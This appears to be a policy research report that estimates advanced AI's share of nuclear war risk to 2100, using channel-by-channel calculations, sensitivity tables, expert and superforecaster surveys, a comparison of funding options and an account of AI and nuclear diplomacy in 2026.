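The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026 does not depend on knowing which shape is right. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. It does not try to win the race or slow AI down. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

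Resilience could lower a peak in risk before or after AGI by making preventive attacks less tempting. But the strategy would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared American dominance. To feel secure, China would need confidence in its own defences and nuclear deterrent.

Timing is another difficulty. In the earlier collection, Mueller warns that a country has to pay for most protective measures in advance, and that private companies may resist them if they reduce efficiency. If AGI arrives in 2028, much of the necessary work will not be finished. The strategy is better suited to timelines of a decade or more.

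### Signs to watch for

Each shape should leave some evidence that outsiders can see. The signs in the table are inferences from the arguments above, and none is conclusive.

| Sign | Shape it favours |
|---|---|
| AI developers stop publishing test results, while governments talk about a deadline for catching up | A peak before AGI |
| Attacks on AI projects escalate from hacking to physical sabotage or assassination | A peak before AGI, or just after it |
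| One country keeps a clear lead in AI and orders large numbers of interceptors, satellites or underwater drones | A peak just after AGI |
| Nuclear states keep more weapons on alert in peacetime, and their decoys repeatedly fail in exercises | A lasting rise |
| Rival countries' AI stays only months apart, and nuclear forces do not react to major advances | Little change |

The evidence so far best fits little change in risk, since no nuclear state has publicly blamed a rival's AI for a change in its own posture, and American and Chinese models are fairly close in ability. But the early years of a peak might look much the same, because governments can revise their ideas quickly. As Delaney points out, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. How governments respond to the next large, obvious jump in AI capabilities should be better evidence than their behaviour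 so far.

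## Combining the channels into one estimate

Suppose AI triples the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe for ten of the 74 years between 2026 and 2100. Those ten years then carry as much risk as 30 ordinary ones, so the whole period carries 94 years' worth of ordinary risk instead of 74. AI accounts for the additional 20, or about 21% of the total.

The same arithmetic works for any number of channels. If T is the number of years to 2100, and channel i adds risk aᵢ for Tᵢ years, then:

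**AI share = (sum of all aᵢTᵢ) / (T + sum of all aᵢTᵢ)**

In the example, a is 2, because tripling a rate adds twice the original. Each product aᵢTᵢ is the number of years of ordinary risk that a channel adds, called "extra years" below. A channel that makes war less likely has a negative aᵢ and subtracts years.

Public health researchers use a formula of the same form. *The economic burden of not meeting food recommendations in Canada* groups people by how much of a recommended food they eat, multiplies each group's share of the population by its additional risk of disease, adds up the results, and divides the total by one plus the total. This report uses periods of years instead of groups of people.

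### Why the level of risk drops out

The formula doesn't include the yearly risk without AI. That number would multiply every term on the top and bottom, so it cancels.

The cancellation is exact only when the risk is small. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives a stricter definition, which compares the probability of the outcome by a given date with and without the risk factor. For the tripling example, this definition gives 21% if the yearly risk without AI is 0.05%, 19% if it is 0.24%, and 14% if it is 0.97%. The simpler formula is therefore good enough for anyone who doesn't already think a nuclear catastrophe is about as likely as not.

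The level of total risk matters again when an estimator converts AI's share into percentage points, a step where it is easy to count AI twice. Some of the more worried participants in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues cited new military technologies, so their totals already include some risk from AI. If AI's share is a tenth, it accounts for about 1.7 of the 17 percentage points of risk that the median expert's forecast implies by 2100. Adding those 1.7 points to the 17 would count them twice and raise the total to nearly 19%.

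If the protective effects outweigh the harmful ones, the sum and the share are both negative. A share of −10% means that nuclear risk would be 10% higher without further AI progress. Negative shares can make the reduction in risk look larger than it is. If AI halved the yearly risk for all 74 years, the sum would be −37 and the share would be −37/37, or −100%. In such cases it is clearer to divide the sum by T and say that AI cuts the risk by half.

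### The inputs

The table multiplies the added risk from each channel by the number of years it applies. Every figure is an assumption or a product of assumptions. Only the proportions of inadvertent and deliberate war and the value of a new arms treaty have any basis in surveys.

The durations are assumptions too. The estimate includes great-power wars, better warning, and errors in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from 2030. It includes faster conventional war and riskier postures from 2032, and new agreements from 2040. Disarming strikes are included from 2040, or from 2035 in the high case, and attacks on AI projects from 2030 to 2050. Each channel starts at full strength, which is unrealistic but easy to check.

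The cases run from the lowest AI share to the highest, so the low case combines small harms with large benefits. Each cell gives the added risk, then the extra years.

| Channel | Years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and cyberattacks in NC3 | 70 | 0.4%: 0.3 | 4%: 2.8 | 20%: 14.0 |
| Faster conventional war and AI advice | 68 | 0.8%: 0.5 | 4%: 2.7 | 16%: 10.9 |
| Disarming strikes | 60 (high case 65) | 0.5%: 0.3 | 5%: 3.0 | 30%: 19.5 |
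| Riskier nuclear postures | 68 | 0.4%: 0.3 | 3%: 2.0 | 15%: 10.2 |
| Great-power wars over shifts in power | 70 | 0.6%: 0.4 | 3%: 2.1 | 12%: 8.4 |
| Attacks on AI projects | 20 | 0.1%: 0.0 | 3%: 0.6 | 18%: 3.6 |
| Better warning and crisis decisions | 70 | −20%: −14.0 | −5%: −3.5 | −0.9%: −0.6 |
| New agreements and commitments | 60 | −5%: −3.0 | −2%: −1.2 | −0.5%: −0.3 |
| **Total extra years** | | **−15.2** | **8.6** | **65.7** |
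| **AI share** | | **−26%** | **10%** | **47%** |

In the central case, the harmful channels add 13.3 years and the protective ones remove 4.7, for a net addition of 8.6. Advanced AI's share of this century's nuclear war risk is therefore 8.6/(74 + 8.6), or about 10%. Without the protective effects, it would be 15%.

Some inputs to the low and high cases contradict each other. In the high case, the estimate for NC3 errors assumes that 50% of nuclear risk comes from inadvertent war, while the estimate for conventional escalation assumes that 80% comes from deliberate war, for a total of 130%. The low case calculates most of its harms by assuming that 8% of the risk is inadvertent, but calculates its benefits by assuming that 50% is. Assuming an even split between inadvertent and deliberate war throughout changes the low case from −26% to −21% and the high case from 47% to 44%.

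### Correcting for overlap

Disarming strikes, riskier postures and attacks on AI projects can all have the same cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI makes nuclear weapons easier to locate, every nuclear power has to assume that it is more likely to lose its own. A state in that position might adopt a launch-on-warning posture, attack its rival's AI project, or fire first in a crisis.

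Epidemiologists have a similar problem with smoking, which raises blood pressure and so causes heart disease. Treating smoking and blood pressure as separate causes gives biased results. In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) propose dividing the total according to the order in which the causes act. Vulnerable forces come early in the nuclear chain, so this calculation counts the shared wars under disarming strikes and removes them from the other two channels.

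The estimates for postures and AI projects were meant to exclude wars in which AI really had made a state's forces vulnerable, but the table applies them even to years when AI has done so. In the central case, there is a 20% chance in any year after 2040 that AI has made some state's forces vulnerable, and a 30% chance that fear of AI has led to a riskier posture. A fifth of the posture risk after 2040 would fall in vulnerable years if the two were unrelated, and two-thirds would if vulnerable forces always led to a riskier posture. If the true figure is half, and the same applies to attacks on AI projects, removing the overlap takes away about 1.1 extra years.

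Adding the channels together also leaves out the ways some of them make each other worse. For example, launch on warning is more dangerous when AI produces more false alarms. In the central case, AI errors raise the number of inadvertent wars by 20%, and riskier postures raise it by 15% on average. Together they raise it by 38% (1.2 × 1.15 = 1.38), three percentage points more than the simple sum of 35%. Inadvertent war is a fifth of the total risk, so the interaction adds 0.6% to the total for 68 years, or 0.4 extra years of risk.

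After both corrections, the central case has 7.9 extra years and the share is still about 10%. The share becomes −22% in the low case and 43% in the high case.

A harder problem is that AI's effects may be concentrated in years that would have been dangerous anyway. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, study the error that arises in medicine when a risk factor is correlated with other causes of the disease. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all futures are tense and, without AI, would be three times as dangerous as the calm ones. Nuclear forces are exposed to AI in 60% of the tense futures and 20% of the calm ones, and this exposure raises the risk by half. Levin's formula uses the average exposure of 40% and attributes 17% of the total risk to AI. The correct share is 20%, because exposure is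 more common in the futures that were already more dangerous.

The combination formula has the same weakness. Rendall and colleagues describe how an AI race could make war more likely while also speeding up military automation, shortening decision times and threatening command systems. If AI's harms arrive together in a period of hostility, 10% is too low. A common cause also makes the high case more plausible than it would be if six unrelated things had to go badly.

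### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values, including the corrections for overlap.

| Assumption | Range tried | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in deliberate wars from faster combat and AI advice | 1% to 20% | 7% to 18% |
| Increase in great-power wars from shifts in power | 1% to 20% | 8% to 16% |
| Increase in nuclear risk if AI makes a state's forces vulnerable | 10% to 75% | 8% to 16% |
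| Increase in inadvertent wars from AI errors and cyberattacks | 5% to 40% | 7% to 13% |
| Deliberate wars that AI prevents | 10% to 0.5% | 5% to 11% |
| Chance that AI makes a state's forces vulnerable | 5% to 40% | 7% to 13% |
| Inadvertent wars that AI prevents | 30% to 5% | 7% to 11% |
| Share of nuclear risk from inadvertent war | 8% to 50% | 9% to 12% |
| Chance that fear of AI leads to a riskier posture | 10% to 60% | 9% to 11% |
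| Chance that leaders decide to attack an AI project | 1% to 10% | 9% to 10% |

No single change moves the share outside 5% to 18%. Assumptions about deliberate war matter most because the central case puts 80% of nuclear risk there. A small proportional change in how often leaders choose to use nuclear weapons outweighs a large change in the number of false alarms.

Experts and superforecasters disagree strongly about how a nuclear war would start, but that disagreement hardly affects the estimate. If inadvertent war makes up more of the risk, AI errors matter more, but so does better warning software, and the channels that lead to deliberate war matter less. Research on how AI affects leaders' decisions in a conventional war would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey on the causes of nuclear war.

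The table leaves out the possibility that AI helps to end nuclear rivalry. A 10% chance of this in 2060, the illustrative figure used earlier, would remove about four years of ordinary risk, or 10% of the century's last 40 years. That would halve the AI share to 5%. An estimator who thinks this is a real possibility should include it, since it affects the estimate more than most of the channels do.

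The uncertainty also raises the estimate, because the high case is much further from the central case than the low case is. If the central case has an 80% chance of being right and the low and high cases have 10% each, the average is 10.5 extra years and the AI share is about 12%. On these assumptions, a fair estimate of the AI share is a tenth to an eighth.

### The share for each time profile

One can also ignore the channels and start from how the risk changes over time. The increases in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate how the size of an increase trades off against its duration.

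| Time profile | Assumed change in the yearly rate | Extra years | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak before AGI, which arrives in 2030 | Doubles for 4 years | 4 | 5% |
| Peak before AGI, which arrives in 2047 | Doubles for 21 years | 21 | 22% |
| Peak just after AGI | Triples for 5 years | 10 | 12% |
| Lasting rise | 20% higher for 60 years | 12 | 14% |
| Little change | 2% higher for 70 years | 1.4 | 2% |

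The central estimate is equivalent to raising the yearly rate by about 11% for 70 years, so it resembles a mild version of the lasting rise. A five-year peak would have to multiply the yearly rate by about 2.6 to add as much risk.

The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the risk will rise both before and during a takeoff, the period in which AI automates scientific research. If AGI arrives in 2030, combining the peak before it with the one just after would add 14 extra years and give a share of 16%. This is above the central estimate, even though the danger would be over by 2035.

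The date of AGI has a larger effect than any row of the sensitivity table, but only for someone who expects nuclear risk to peak before AGI arrives. The estimate by channel gives little weight to such a peak, because it includes attacks on AI projects but little else that depends on AGI being close. Anyone convinced by the arguments for a peak should expect a higher share, especially if AGI is still decades away.

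### Checking the result against the surveys

One test is to compare forecasts for different dates. If AI tripled the yearly risk for ten years in the 2030s, the average yearly risk from 2031 to 2050 would be double its normal level. The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament instead imply an almost constant yearly risk until 2050. A rise of about 11%, as in the central estimate, would be too small to see in these forecasts.

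The test counts against a large peak only to the extent that the forecasters considered one, and the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release.

The 2024 survey can be compared more directly with the central estimate, which attributes about 3% of all nuclear risk to AI errors and cyberattacks in NC3. Superforecasters in the survey expected a moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3 to remove 7% of nuclear risk, and experts expected it to remove 20%. Using those figures for this channel would raise the total AI share to 13% or 25%, respectively.

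Part of the gap arises because the experts gave high estimates of policies' effects in general. Their separate estimates for the six general policies sum to 94%, but their joint estimate is 50%. Scaling the separate estimates down proportionally to sum to 50% reduces the effect of the AI moratorium from 20% to just under 11%, and the total AI share from 25% to about 16%. The superforecasters' answers don't need this adjustment because their sum is already close to their joint estimate.

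The rest may be because the moratorium would also cover today's AI, and because some participants credited it with the good relations that would make it possible. Neither reason clearly explains the whole difference, so the survey is a reason to suspect that the central figure for NC3 is somewhat low. It does not support a total share near the high case.

Agreement with the 2024 survey on other points would be weak evidence for this estimate, because several of the inputs came from that survey. The much larger shares in the LEAP survey cover every kind of catastrophe, not just nuclear war, so they can't be used to test this estimate.

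### Common mistakes

The combined estimate comes from adding the channels' extra years first and dividing once. In the high case, this gives a share of 47% for the six harmful channels. Adding their separate shares of 16%, 13%, 21%, 12%, 10% and 5% overstates the total at 77%.

Averaging AI's shares from scenarios that can't both happen is also a mistake, because a scenario with a higher total risk should count for more. The midpoint of LEAP's shares for rapid and slow AI progress, 67% and 30%, is about 49%, but the total risk is more than twice as high in the rapid scenario. If the two were equally likely, the average risk from AI would be 6% (the mean of 10% and 2%) and the average total risk about 11% (the mean of 15% and 7%), so AI's share would be about 55%.

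Finding the right weights is also difficult. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the LEAP panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid progress) in December 2030, so their answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be slow might still expect a third of the panel to choose a different scenario.

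Finally, people tend to overrate scenarios that are easy to picture. Bombing a rival's data centres contributes only 0.6 of the 13.3 extra years of harm in the central case, though it is easier to picture than a slow arms race. With the central inputs, the chance that such an attack happens and provokes military retaliation within two decades is about 1%.

The first step of a vivid scenario is often less likely than it feels. In 2022, forecasters surveyed by Wehsener and colleagues gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident with military casualties between the United States and China before 2028. A story in which two fleets of drones start a nuclear war over Taiwan requires such an incident, then a failure to contain it, then a decision to use nuclear weapons, then more than 10 million deaths. Each added detail makes the story less likely, even though it also makes it more convincing.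 Writing down a probability for each step, as in the estimate for attacks on AI projects, is a simple way to guard against this mistake.

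## Whether nuclear security becomes part of AI risk reduction

Donors and governments can't decide what to fund just from knowing that further AI progress accounts for roughly a tenth of nuclear risk, because measures differ in which wars they could prevent. A hotline between leaders might prevent a war whatever started the crisis, while a rule about AI in warning systems can prevent only the wars that such AI would cause.

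### Comparing a general measure with an AI measure

Let h be the part of nuclear risk that comes from AI's harmful effects, e the fraction of those harms that an AI measure would prevent, and g the fraction of all nuclear risk that a general measure would remove. If both measures cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the AI measure is the better choice only if:

**h × e > g**

In the central estimate, h should be 15% rather than the AI share of 10%, because the share subtracts the wars that AI prevents.

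If an unusually successful set of AI policies prevented half of AI's harms, it would remove just under 8% of nuclear risk. In the 2024 survey, the median superforecaster thought a secure crisis communications network would remove 15%, and the median expert thought 25%. AI's harms would have to make up more than 30% of nuclear risk for the AI policies to exceed the superforecasters' estimate, and more than 50% to exceed the experts'. In the high case, where the harms make up about 44%, the policies would remove about 22%, which is more than the superforecasters' estimate but less than the experts'.

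The comparison may overstate the network's benefit. The experts were generous to every policy, and some participants pointed out that states have left existing hotlines unused. A hotline also does little to stop a leader who understands the rival's intentions and decides to attack. If the network would remove only 5% of the risk, the AI policies would be better. But no single AI policy could halve all the harms, because they come from warning software, submarine detection and fear of a rival's progress.

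### What $500 million would buy

Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine giving $500 million to a nonprofit team whose only goal was to get one policy adopted. Participants ranked nine policies by how much they would want the money spent on each, taking into account the policy's effect, its chances of adoption and the difference the funding would make.

Both groups ranked the crisis communications network first, fail-safe reviews second, and the AI policy, which includes a moratorium on high-risk uses in NC3, third. Among the experts, the AI policy was barely behind the reviews, with an average rank of 3.6 against 3.5. The gap was larger among the superforecasters, at 3.9 against 3.3. When asked which policies they most wanted adopted, regardless of funding, the experts also preferred ratifying the nuclear test ban to the AI policy. They apparently thought money could do more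 for the AI policy than for a treaty that has been awaiting ratification since the 1990s.

The table shows the median chance of adoption without and with the money. The cut in risk is an inference, calculated by multiplying the increase in that chance by the median estimate of the policy's effect.

| Policy | Chance of adoption (experts) | Cut in nuclear risk (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) | Cut in nuclear risk (superforecasters) |
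|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear states | 15% to 30% | 3.0% | 7% to 10% | 0.3% |
| Crisis communications network | 15% to 25% | 2.5% | 10% to 18% | 1.2% |
| AI risk framework and moratorium | 20% to 30% | 2.0% | 9% to 12% | 0.2% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% to 20% | 1.0% | 4% to 5% | 0.03% |
| Test ban ratified | 6.5% to 10% | 0.4% | 5% to 7% | 0.1% |
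| Treaty against making material for weapons signed | 5% to 6.5% | 0.1% | 5% to 9% | 0.1% |

The order of the experts' top three is not robust. Williams and colleagues also calculated how many times more likely each participant thought adoption would become with funding. The experts' median was 1.4 times for the network and 1.5 times for the AI policy and the reviews. Applying those multipliers to the starting chances gives 2% for the AI policy and 1.5% each for the network and the reviews, which puts the AI policy first. For the superforecasters, the network ranks first with either method.

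A donor who trusts the experts could therefore reasonably choose any of the three, but one who trusts the superforecasters should prefer the network, which, by the table's figures, would reduce risk almost six times as much as the AI policy.

The two groups also disagree about whether these measures are worth the money. The experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and on their figures the network grant would cut that by 0.125 percentage points. Since a catastrophe kills at least 10 million people, the grant would prevent at least 12,500 deaths on average, at a cost of $40,000 or less per death prevented. On the superforecasters' figures, the cost is about $420,000. The AI policy would cost $50,000 per death prevented on the experts' figures and about $2.4 million on the superforecasters'. The total level of nuclear risk hardly affects the share that runs through AI, but it greatly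 affects whether nuclear work of any kind is worth funding.

### The case for merging the fields

Few people know both AI and nuclear deterrence, which is the most practical argument for bringing the fields together. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI specialists understand the technology best but are not experts on deterrence, while nuclear specialists may not be up to date on frontier AI. Either group working alone can make large mistakes. An AI researcher may assume that a superhuman system would find every submarine, and a naval analyst may forecast 20 years of slow progress without considering that AI might speed up the research.

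Nuclear organisations cannot ignore AI. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, mainly for interpreting large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, quoted that remark in July in a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's published version of the speech, endorses the assembly organisers' view that nobody can understand or govern AI and nuclear weapons in isolation any longer.

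The two fields also deal with the same governments. The United States and China lead in AI and are nuclear rivals, so an agreement that made either less afraid of losing an AI race would also weaken a motive for preventive attack. Lalwani advised officials to speak carefully about racing to advanced AI, because the idea that the winner will gain a wonder weapon could make nuclear competition worse.

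Verification is another shared problem. Inspectors need to count missiles without revealing where to strike them, and to check what a data centre is doing without revealing how to copy the model. Experts in arms control verification should have something to teach people starting work on AI verification.

Concern about AI may help win support for measures that have little to do with it. Many participants in the 2024 survey thought that worries about AI and cyberattacks might persuade states to conduct fail-safe reviews. These reviews would also look for faulty radars, ambiguous procedures and tired crews.

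### The case against

If the central estimate is right, about nine-tenths of nuclear risk would remain without further AI progress, so an organisation that moved most of its staff to AI would neglect the larger part of the problem. Kimball's speech on AI began with rising tension between nuclear states, new weapons, China's growing arsenal, the end of New START and nuclear threats against countries without nuclear weapons. Kimball presented AI as something that makes these dangers worse.

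If nuclear security becomes part of AI risk reduction, it might also lose the people it needs to study AI's effects. The estimate of AI's share of nuclear war risk depends most on how leaders would behave in a conventional war, and someone who knows Pakistani doctrine or the Russian general staff can judge that better than someone who knows how to train a model. Nuclear policy is a small field that depends on a few donors. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the field. If AI money replaces what the field has lost, specialists will have good reason to add AI to their grant proposals whether or not it improves the research.

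Much of AI safety research would not help either, because it tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and an AI system that finds submarines as intended still threatens deterrence. In the central estimate, disarming strikes, riskier postures, shifts in power and attacks on AI projects account for 7.7 of the 13.3 extra years of harm, and none of these requires an AI system to malfunction. Diplomacy, export policy and military planning would help reduce these risks, so nuclear security has more in common with AI governance than with technical safety research.

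Nuclear war is also a modest part of the case for reducing AI risk. On the nuclear experts' forecasts, the nuclear war risk that runs through AI is about 1.7 percentage points by 2100, whereas the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe under rapid progress. People who accept the 10% estimate already have enough reason to work on AI, and the nuclear risk probably won't persuade those who reject it.

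These considerations favour a shared specialty over a merger of the two fields. AI's share of nuclear risk, a tenth, is more than enough to justify having people work on AI and nuclear weapons together, but not to reorganise either field around that work. The answer would be different near the high case, where AI's share is 43%. Even then, most of the extra work would be about states and weapons, and nuclear specialists would have to do much of it.

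### What organisations and funders have done

The largest recent effort to connect nuclear security with AI risk reduction is a joint programme of the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in November 1945, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for campaigning on AI risk. More than 300 people attended its workshops on AI and nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cybersecurity and military uses. The institute paid for the workshops and the federation's final report, *Converging Risks* (May 2026), but the report's funding statement does not include the amount.

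The programme tried not to rely on one forecast of AI. *Converging Risks* describes three views: that AI is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and that it may become an autonomous power beyond human control. It recommends policies that would be useful under more than one of these views, and these policies do not require an estimate of AI's share of nuclear war risk. For systems close to nuclear weapons, they include independent reviews, audit logs, tests of how people use the software, and stricter approval for riskier uses. They also include hiring enough government technical staff to judge AI companies' claims independently.

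SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative both published studies of AI in 2025 alongside their existing nuclear work. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has instead proposed CATALINK, a network that would let the leaders of all nuclear states talk in pairs or groups even after cyberattacks or physical damage. Williams and colleagues gave it as an example of the network that participants ranked first.

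Donors who care about AI can fund nuclear research without turning it into AI research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2024 survey, which was mostly about ordinary nuclear policy. Only one of the six general policies in the survey concerned AI.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have mostly treated nuclear security and AI risk separately. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military memorandum may matter more for nuclear risk, since it should apply to any crisis.

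The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and President Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

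Trump and Xi discussed AI as a separate matter. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This is broader than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) comes from a television interview, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

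China has refused to negotiate over the size of its arsenal, yet it accepted two AI agreements with the United States in three months. AI talks may therefore be a way to start discussing nuclear risks that China would otherwise avoid discussing. A less hopeful explanation is that these agreements were easy to accept because neither side had to give anything up.

At the UN, adding nuclear weapons to the subject of AI has made agreement harder. On 6 November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and one on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The texts differed in other ways, but the nuclear resolution's 51 fewer votes in favour suggest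 that many governments are more willing to discuss military AI than nuclear forces. The nuclear resolution put the issue on the committee's agenda again for 2026, according to RSIS (2026).

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, though Russia's opposition weakened that commitment (Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The rules could reduce the danger of accidental clashes between drones, but they are not about nuclear weapons.

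On 4 December, the conference of countries that reject nuclear weapons called for human control of all weapons. Almost 150 countries attended, including some that had only signed the treaty or came as observers. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear states despite their boycott. Around the same time, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France expanded compensation for victims, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Investigating and compensating past harm is much easier than accepting outside rules for nuclear command, so these steps are weak evidence that similar pressure would work on AI.

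### Which interventions depend on the AI share

A simple test is whether an intervention would still be worth funding for nuclear reasons if further AI progress added no nuclear risk. The answers below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Intervention | Worth funding if AI added no nuclear risk? | How AI changes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | Yes | Leaders could use it to check whether an alarming recording is fake |
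| Fail-safe reviews | Yes | More valuable as AI enters warning systems and helps attackers find flaws |
| Less reliance on launch on warning | Yes | Would remove most of the risk from AI errors as well |
| A successor to New START | Yes | AI could help check compliance |
| AI specialists in nuclear policymaking | Hardly, but it is cheap | The larger the share, the more costly their absence |
| Moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3 | Only for the AI of today | Depends almost entirely on the share due to NC3 |
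| Testing standards for AI warning software | Only for the AI of today | Also needed to gain AI's benefits |
| Hardening and duplicating data centres | No | Depends on the risk of attacks on AI projects |
| Agreements to monitor AI development | No | Other AI risks could justify them |

The first four are worthwhile whether AI's share of the risk is 5% or 40%, so a funder can support them without settling on a figure. Lalwani's similar list of "no-regrets" steps includes checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keeping communication channels open between rivals, and bringing AI and nuclear experts into the same meetings.

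The share matters most for the moratorium and for hardening data centres, but the estimate for the relevant channel is more useful than the overall share. A donor considering the moratorium needs to know how much risk AI adds through NC3, which is about 3% of the total in the central case. A large share from submarine detection would not be a reason to fund the moratorium. The case for testing standards depends less on the share, because the standards could both prevent AI errors and help states adopt software that reduces false alarms.

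Agreements to monitor AI development are the one item that belongs mainly to AI risk reduction. Successful agreements could make preventive attacks and fear-driven changes in nuclear posture less likely, but their supporters mostly want them for other reasons. A nuclear funder should probably contribute expertise on verification and leave most of the cost to donors who are worried about AI itself.
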